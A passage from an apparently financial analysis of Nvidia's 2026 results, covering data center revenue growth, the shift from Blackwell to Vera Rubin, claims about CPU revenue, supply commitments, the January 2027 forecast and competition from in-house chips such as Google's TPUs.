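| Nearly $20 billion of CPU revenue in the year | No sales figure yet, and the stand-alone version looks doubtful |
| A growing share of leading AI developers' computing | No published figure, but probably correct |

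### The July and October quarters

Data center revenue rose to $89.0 billion in the July 2026 quarter, up 18% from the previous quarter and 117% from a year earlier, according to Nvidia (2026). In the October quarter it reached $107.6 billion, up 21% and 110%. The quarterly increase grew from $12.9 billion in April to $13.8 billion in July and $18.6 billion in October. The 117% rate somewhat overstates underlying growth, because the end of H20 sales had reduced revenue in the July 2025 quarter.

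Total revenue beat Nvidia's forecasts by $5.2 billion in July and $7.8 billion in October. Of the $7.8 billion, $2.4 billion came from Hopper sales to China, which the company had left out of its forecast.

When customers want more than Nvidia can make, revenue mostly measures output. Revenue in these two quarters shows that Nvidia and its suppliers raised output by about a fifth each time and that customers bought it, but not how much more customers would have bought.

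On the August call, Kress said customers' forecasts implied that Nvidia's revenue would double in the next fiscal year, and that the cloud industry's backlog (services customers have ordered but not yet received) exceeded $2 trillion. The backlog is firmer evidence of demand because forecasts don't commit customers to buy. But some of the backlog comes from AI developers that will need investors' money to pay for their orders.

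Huang again attributed demand to agents, which he said need 15 to 100 times as much computing as a person using AI directly. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Signals Business as Usual Under Interim CEO* reports that sovereign revenue more than tripled in the October quarter and that revenue from "physical AI", such as robots and self-driving cars, nearly tripled.

### Progress towards $1 trillion

In November 2025, Nvidia executives cited "visibility" into $500 billion of spending on the company's most advanced chips over the next 14 months, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025). By spring 2026, the figure was $1 trillion for the period through the end of 2027. Kress said in May that she had "full confidence" in that figure.

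Nvidia's data center revenue from the April 2025 quarter to the October 2026 quarter totaled about $465 billion. Hopper and other older products account for roughly $25 billion of that, based on Rasgon's estimates of early Blackwell sales. The remaining $440 billion includes networking. If Nvidia counts networking towards the $1 trillion, it needs another $560 billion in the five quarters to January 2028, or $112 billion a quarter, which is only slightly more than it sold in the October 2026 quarter.

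Without networking, the total so far is about $355 billion. Nvidia would then need $129 billion a quarter, about 50% more than comparable sales in October.

The broader count is probably the right one. On the August call, Rasgon said Nvidia's company-wide forecast for fiscal 2028 was about $200 billion higher than the $1 trillion, and Huang did not object to the comparison. Some of the extra money would come from products the $1 trillion leaves out, including stand-alone CPUs, and some from higher prices. Even so, Nvidia should reach the target unless sales almost stop growing.

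### Hyperscale and ACIE

The April figures here are the revised ones that Nvidia published in August.

| Revenue, $ billion | April 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 | Change, April to October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale | 43.1 | 48.7 | 60.1 | 39% |
| ACIE | 32.2 | 40.3 | 47.5 | 48% |
| Data center total | 75.2 | 89.0 | 107.6 | 43% |
| ACIE's share | 43% | 45% | 44% | |

Huang said in May that he expected both categories to grow very fast and ACIE to grow faster. He has been right so far, but ACIE's lead is narrow and most of it came in the July quarter. In the October quarter, Hyperscale grew 23% from the previous quarter and ACIE grew 18%.

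The growth gap looks much larger in annual rates, which Tom's Hardware gives as 195% for ACIE and 71% for Hyperscale. ACIE had shrunk to 31% of data center revenue in the October 2025 quarter, so its growth is measured from an unusually low base.

Nvidia was wrong about where the October quarter's growth would come from. Kress had said in August that ACIE would supply most of it, and that Hyperscale's growth would speed up again in the January quarter as more Vera Rubin systems became available. Instead, Hyperscale supplied $11.4 billion of the $18.6 billion increase. The most likely explanation is that hyperscalers received and installed Vera Rubin systems sooner than Nvidia had planned. H200 sales to Chinese internet companies may also have added up to $2.4 billion to Hyperscale revenue.

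### What became of Blackwell

A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has the same layout as the Blackwell rack, with 72 Rubin GPUs and one Vera CPU for every two GPUs. Nvidia expected Vera Rubin to account for about 20% of data center revenue in the October quarter. It accounted for nearly $20 billion, or just under 19%. Observer reported that Google, Microsoft and Oracle already had the racks running in their clouds.

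The rest of the data center business brought in about $88 billion, slightly less than the whole business's $89.0 billion in the July quarter. Hopper sales to China grew between the two quarters. Without them, the remainder fell 3%, from a little over $88 billion to about $85 billion. That remainder is mostly Blackwell and its networking, so after more than a year of growth, Blackwell sales had stopped growing and probably fell slightly.

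Tom's Hardware nevertheless lists continued growth in Blackwell Ultra among the quarter's results. Both can be true if sales of the original Blackwell fell while Blackwell Ultra sales rose, or if the growth in Blackwell Ultra is measured against a year earlier.

Either weaker demand for Blackwell or a planned switch to Rubin would produce these numbers. Blackwell and Rubin both need advanced packaging, high-bandwidth memory and space in the same assembly plants. If a packaging plant gives a tenth of its time to Rubin, it makes a tenth fewer Blackwell processors, even while customers are waiting for them. Some customers may also have postponed Blackwell orders because Rubin was only months away, which would weaken demand for Blackwell but not for Nvidia's products overall.

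Prices and write-downs help more than revenue in choosing between these explanations, because revenue records only what Nvidia delivered. If Nvidia had built Blackwell systems that it could not sell, it would have had to book inventory provisions, which lower gross margin, and owners with spare machines would have cut their rental prices. But gross margin barely moved in the October quarter, and rental prices for Blackwell Ultra had risen sharply, so a planned change of product is much more likely.

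The change also makes revenue a poorer measure of how much computing capacity Nvidia is adding. At Nvidia's figures of $25 billion per gigawatt for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin, the July quarter's $88 billion would equip about 3.5 gigawatts. The October quarter's $85 billion of Blackwell and $20 billion of Vera Rubin would equip about 3.9 gigawatts. Revenue grew 21% in the October quarter, but the new systems' power needs grew only about 11%. These gigawatt estimates are rough because not every customer buys the full set of products behind Nvidia's figures. Still, about half of the October growth seems to have come from selling more expensive equipment for each gigawatt.

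The same ambiguity will probably return each year. Nvidia plans to introduce Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and another generation, Feynman, in 2028, according to Kerravala.

### The $20 billion of CPUs

AI agents have given CPUs a larger role in data centers. The model runs on GPUs, but an agent also searches the web, opens files and runs programs, and most of that work happens on CPUs. If the CPU is slow, the GPUs wait for its results. Nvidia therefore sells its Vera CPU on its own as well as inside Rubin racks. In May Kress said Vera would be up to 1.5 times as fast per core as processors based on x86, the design that Intel and AMD use, with twice the performance per watt.

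Kress also said Nvidia had visibility to nearly $20 billion "in total CPU revenue this year". When Vivek Arya asked whether this included the CPUs in Vera Rubin racks, Huang said all $20 billion was for stand-alone CPUs. In August Kress described it as "demand for approximately $20 billion in total server CPUs". The word "total" suggests she was including CPUs sold with GPUs. "Demand" is also a weaker claim than "revenue", because Nvidia may not be able to deliver everything customers want.

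Huang's version looks hard to reach. Nvidia's previous CPU, Grace, brought in just over $5 billion in the twelve months to July 2026, and Vera had only recently entered full production. Most of the $20 billion would have to come in the October and January quarters. If stand-alone CPUs had brought in $7 billion in the October quarter outside the Rubin figure, Blackwell sales would have fallen by more than 10% rather than 3%. Nvidia has not disclosed CPU revenue for that quarter. In November it expected total CPU revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028, but that forecast is hard to judge without a fiscal 2027 figure.

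### Computing for the leading AI developers

Kress said in May that Nvidia's share of leading AI developers' computing was increasing and would grow significantly. This is the vaguest of the forecasts because Nvidia has never published the share.

Nvidia's share will probably grow, mainly because it started with almost no business at Anthropic, so any large deployment there would raise its share unless it lost business elsewhere. OpenAI's commitments also suggest an increase. But Nvidia has invested in both companies, so a larger share would only partly reflect the merits of its processors.

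### Packaging, memory and $390 billion of commitments

Besides dies and memory, a finished processor needs a substrate, a small layered board that carries power and signals. A shortage of memory, substrates or packaging time can delay the processor even if TSMC has made enough wafers.

On the August call, Jim Schneider of Goldman Sachs asked Huang to rank the shortages. Huang declined, saying "our entire supply chain is challenged". Nvidia's contracts better indicate where the limits are. In November it announced partnerships with Samsung Electro-Mechanics and Kinsus for substrates and with SPIL for packaging, Tom's Hardware reported. Kress also indicated that Nvidia could help suppliers expand sooner by paying them in advance or in other ways.

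Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. They equaled about six quarters of product costs at the April quarter's rate, twelve at July's and thirteen at October's. Nvidia attributed the October increase mainly to memory purchases covering several years, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* gives the $160 billion figure for July, but total supply commitments rose by the same amount from April, so the figure may describe that increase rather than memory alone.

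Nvidia expects to take $69 billion of the $390 billion by the end of January 2027, $203 billion in fiscal 2028, $92 billion in fiscal 2029 and $26 billion after that. The $69 billion is nearly twice the roughly $37 billion it should cost to produce what Nvidia sells in the January quarter, so the company seems to be building up stock for the following year.

Nvidia has already committed to $203 billion of purchases. At the gross margin it expects, the roughly $740 billion of revenue in its forecast for fiscal 2028 would cost about $204 billion to produce. The commitments therefore almost exactly match what the forecast requires, although some of the purchases will go into later products and some sales will come from existing stock.

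Kress said in August that the supply commitments gave Nvidia confidence in its growth. They are good evidence that Nvidia can deliver its products, but they do not oblige customers to buy them. If revenue grew 40% instead of 75%, Nvidia would need only about $163 billion of supplies and would have $40 billion more than it needed. By comparison, its H20 charge was $4.5 billion.

Nvidia might not lose the whole $40 billion, because it could use some memory in later products, postpone deliveries or sell capacity to others. A part designed for one processor would be harder to reuse or resell than standard memory. But a fall in orders would also reduce the cash available to pay suppliers. At the end of July, Nvidia held $56.6 billion in cash and debt securities, about a fifth of its supply commitments at that date, so it has to pay for most of them out of future sales.

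A shortage can also make orders overstate demand. A customer that expects to receive only 70% of its order has a reason to order more than it needs. When supply improves, customers cut these orders just as more parts become available. When Nvidia raised its growth forecast in November, it credited stronger demand and more manufacturing capacity, but it did not say how much of customers' demand was covered by binding contracts.

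### The January 2027 forecast on 13 weeks

Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the January 2027 quarter, 12% more than in the October quarter. But the January quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13. At the same weekly rate, 13 weeks would bring in about $121 billion, only 4% more than in the October quarter. That would be a sharp slowdown after quarterly growth of 18% and 20%.

Part of it comes from the halt in Hopper sales to China. If October's total excluded those sales, growth on a 13-week basis would be about 6%.

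Nvidia has also forecast cautiously, beating the middle of its range by about 6% in July and 7% in October. If it beat its forecast by a similar margin again, revenue adjusted to 13 weeks would be around $128 billion, about 10% more than in October. The adjustment assumes that Nvidia earns the same revenue each week, which may be wrong if deliveries depend on a fixed number of memory stacks rather than on working days. The extra week would then add little, and the underlying growth rate would be closer to 12%.

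Annual growth is slowing too. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $68.1 billion for the January 2026 quarter. The forecast is 91% above that, or 77% when adjusted to 13 weeks, compared with growth of 103% in the October quarter.

The forecast for fiscal 2028 requires growth to speed up again. From a 13-week revenue level of $121 billion, Nvidia would have to grow about 18% in each of the next four quarters to reach $740 billion for the year. It grew that fast in the July and October 2026 quarters. Higher prices from the first quarter of fiscal 2028 will help, as will Vera Rubin's higher revenue per gigawatt. The forecast depends heavily on new supply arriving on time, and a weak January quarter alone would not show that customers had lost interest.

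### Rival processors

Several of Nvidia's largest customers design their own AI processors, including Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), Amazon's Trainium and a Microsoft chip. Broadcom helps companies turn such designs into finished chips. AMD, like Nvidia, sells GPUs to other companies.

Sales figures tend to understate how much computing capacity these rivals supply. When Google installs a TPU for its own use, it records a cost, and only its suppliers record a sale. That sale is also smaller than Nvidia's would be. If Nvidia charges $100 for equipment that costs $25 to make, a design partner with a 50% margin would charge $50 for equipment that costs the same to make. If both products performed equally well, the partner could supply half of the world's new computing capacity and receive only a third of the revenue.

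Google has the strongest business among the companies that design their own chips. Sales of TPU systems contributed to 103% revenue growth at Google Cloud in the third quarter of 2026, Observer reported. The investor Tomasz Tunguz called Google's TPU business "monstrous". Google Cloud also rents out Nvidia GPUs and sells software, so its growth rate doesn't measure TPU sales alone. Nvidia's total revenue also grew 103% in the October quarter.

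Hyperscalers' total spending gives a rough idea of how much could already be going to their own chips. Kress expected the five largest to spend nearly $800 billion in 2026, or about $200 billion a quarter. If all of that went to Blackwell sites, where Nvidia equipment accounts for $25 billion of a $50 billion data center, Nvidia would receive $100 billion a quarter. Its Hyperscale revenue averaged about $51 billion a quarter over the three quarters to October, so up to half of the spending might have gone to sites with other processors. The true share is probably well below half, because hyperscalers also buy ordinary servers and pay for buildings that will not hold processors until later.

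Hyperscalers' spending gives some support to the view that Nvidia is losing share. Nvidia's Hyperscale revenue grew 71% in the October quarter, less than the 90% to 100% growth that Ben Reitzes expected in hyperscalers' capital spending in 2026, although Nvidia's overall data center revenue grew 110%.

The company that Nvidia moved into Hyperscale makes this comparison unreliable. That company bought about $5 billion in the October 2025 quarter. If it bought nothing a year later, sales to the category's other customers grew 98%, in line with their spending, but if it bought $10 billion, those sales grew only 65%. Shortages may also have prevented hyperscalers from buying as much as they wanted.

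Those who expect rivals to take more share point first to inference, where a company that runs the same few models all day can get by with a simpler chip of its own. Google can also offer cloud customers a choice between TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. Lior Prosor of the venture fund Deep33 told Observer that Nvidia may lose some of the inference market. Tunguz asked whether it was healthy for Nvidia to sell to companies whose chips "will ultimately compete" with its own.

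The shortage of Nvidia's GPUs also helps its rivals. A customer who cannot get enough of them has a reason to make its software run on other processors, which will make those processors easier to buy later. But the rivals need memory and packaging too, and Nvidia has reserved so much of both that it is harder for them to supply the customers Nvidia cannot serve.

Huang disputed the premise in May, saying that Nvidia was gaining inference share "very, very quickly". He pointed to the arrival of Anthropic and the growing number of companies developing advanced models, and said that nearly all inference in the ACIE category ran on Nvidia. This is a strong argument against Trainium, which Amazon makes for its own data centers. It is weaker against AMD, which sells to the same kinds of customers as Nvidia, and would be weaker against Google if Google sold more TPU systems to others.

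Nvidia has also introduced the Groq 3 LPX, a specialized inference product. Its processors keep the model in SRAM, which is memory built into the chip. They can read SRAM extremely quickly, but it holds little data, so the system produces fewer tokens in total and handles long inputs less well. In August, Kress said the LPX produced nearly four times as many tokens a second as the next best alternative in a test by the research firm Artificial Analysis.

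Huang expects such chips to remain a niche. A service would add LPX racks to its Vera Rubin systems to sell very fast answers at a higher price. In May, he estimated that part of the market at much less than 20%. Still, by selling the LPX, Nvidia concedes part of its critics' case, that one kind of processor is not the best choice for every kind of inference.

Amazon's August order for 2 million more Nvidia GPUs is stronger evidence of demand for them than anything Huang said, because Amazon has its own chip, Trainium, and knows exactly what it costs. Cloud customers ask for Nvidia hardware by name, and Amazon would lose their business if it offered only Trainium. The order shows that Amazon needs both kinds of processor, but not how the proportions will change.

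Nvidia could also lose market share and still meet its forecasts. If the market doubled while its share fell from 80% to 70%, its sales would rise 75%, the growth it expects for fiscal 2028. Kress expects hyperscalers' capital spending to grow about 63% in 2027. If ACIE keeps growing 100% a year, the rate Huang gave in August, Hyperscale would have to grow only about 55%, more slowly than that spending, for the data center business to grow 75%. Nvidia's share of hyperscalers' spending could then fall without the decline being visible in its total revenue until demand outside Hyperscale slowed.
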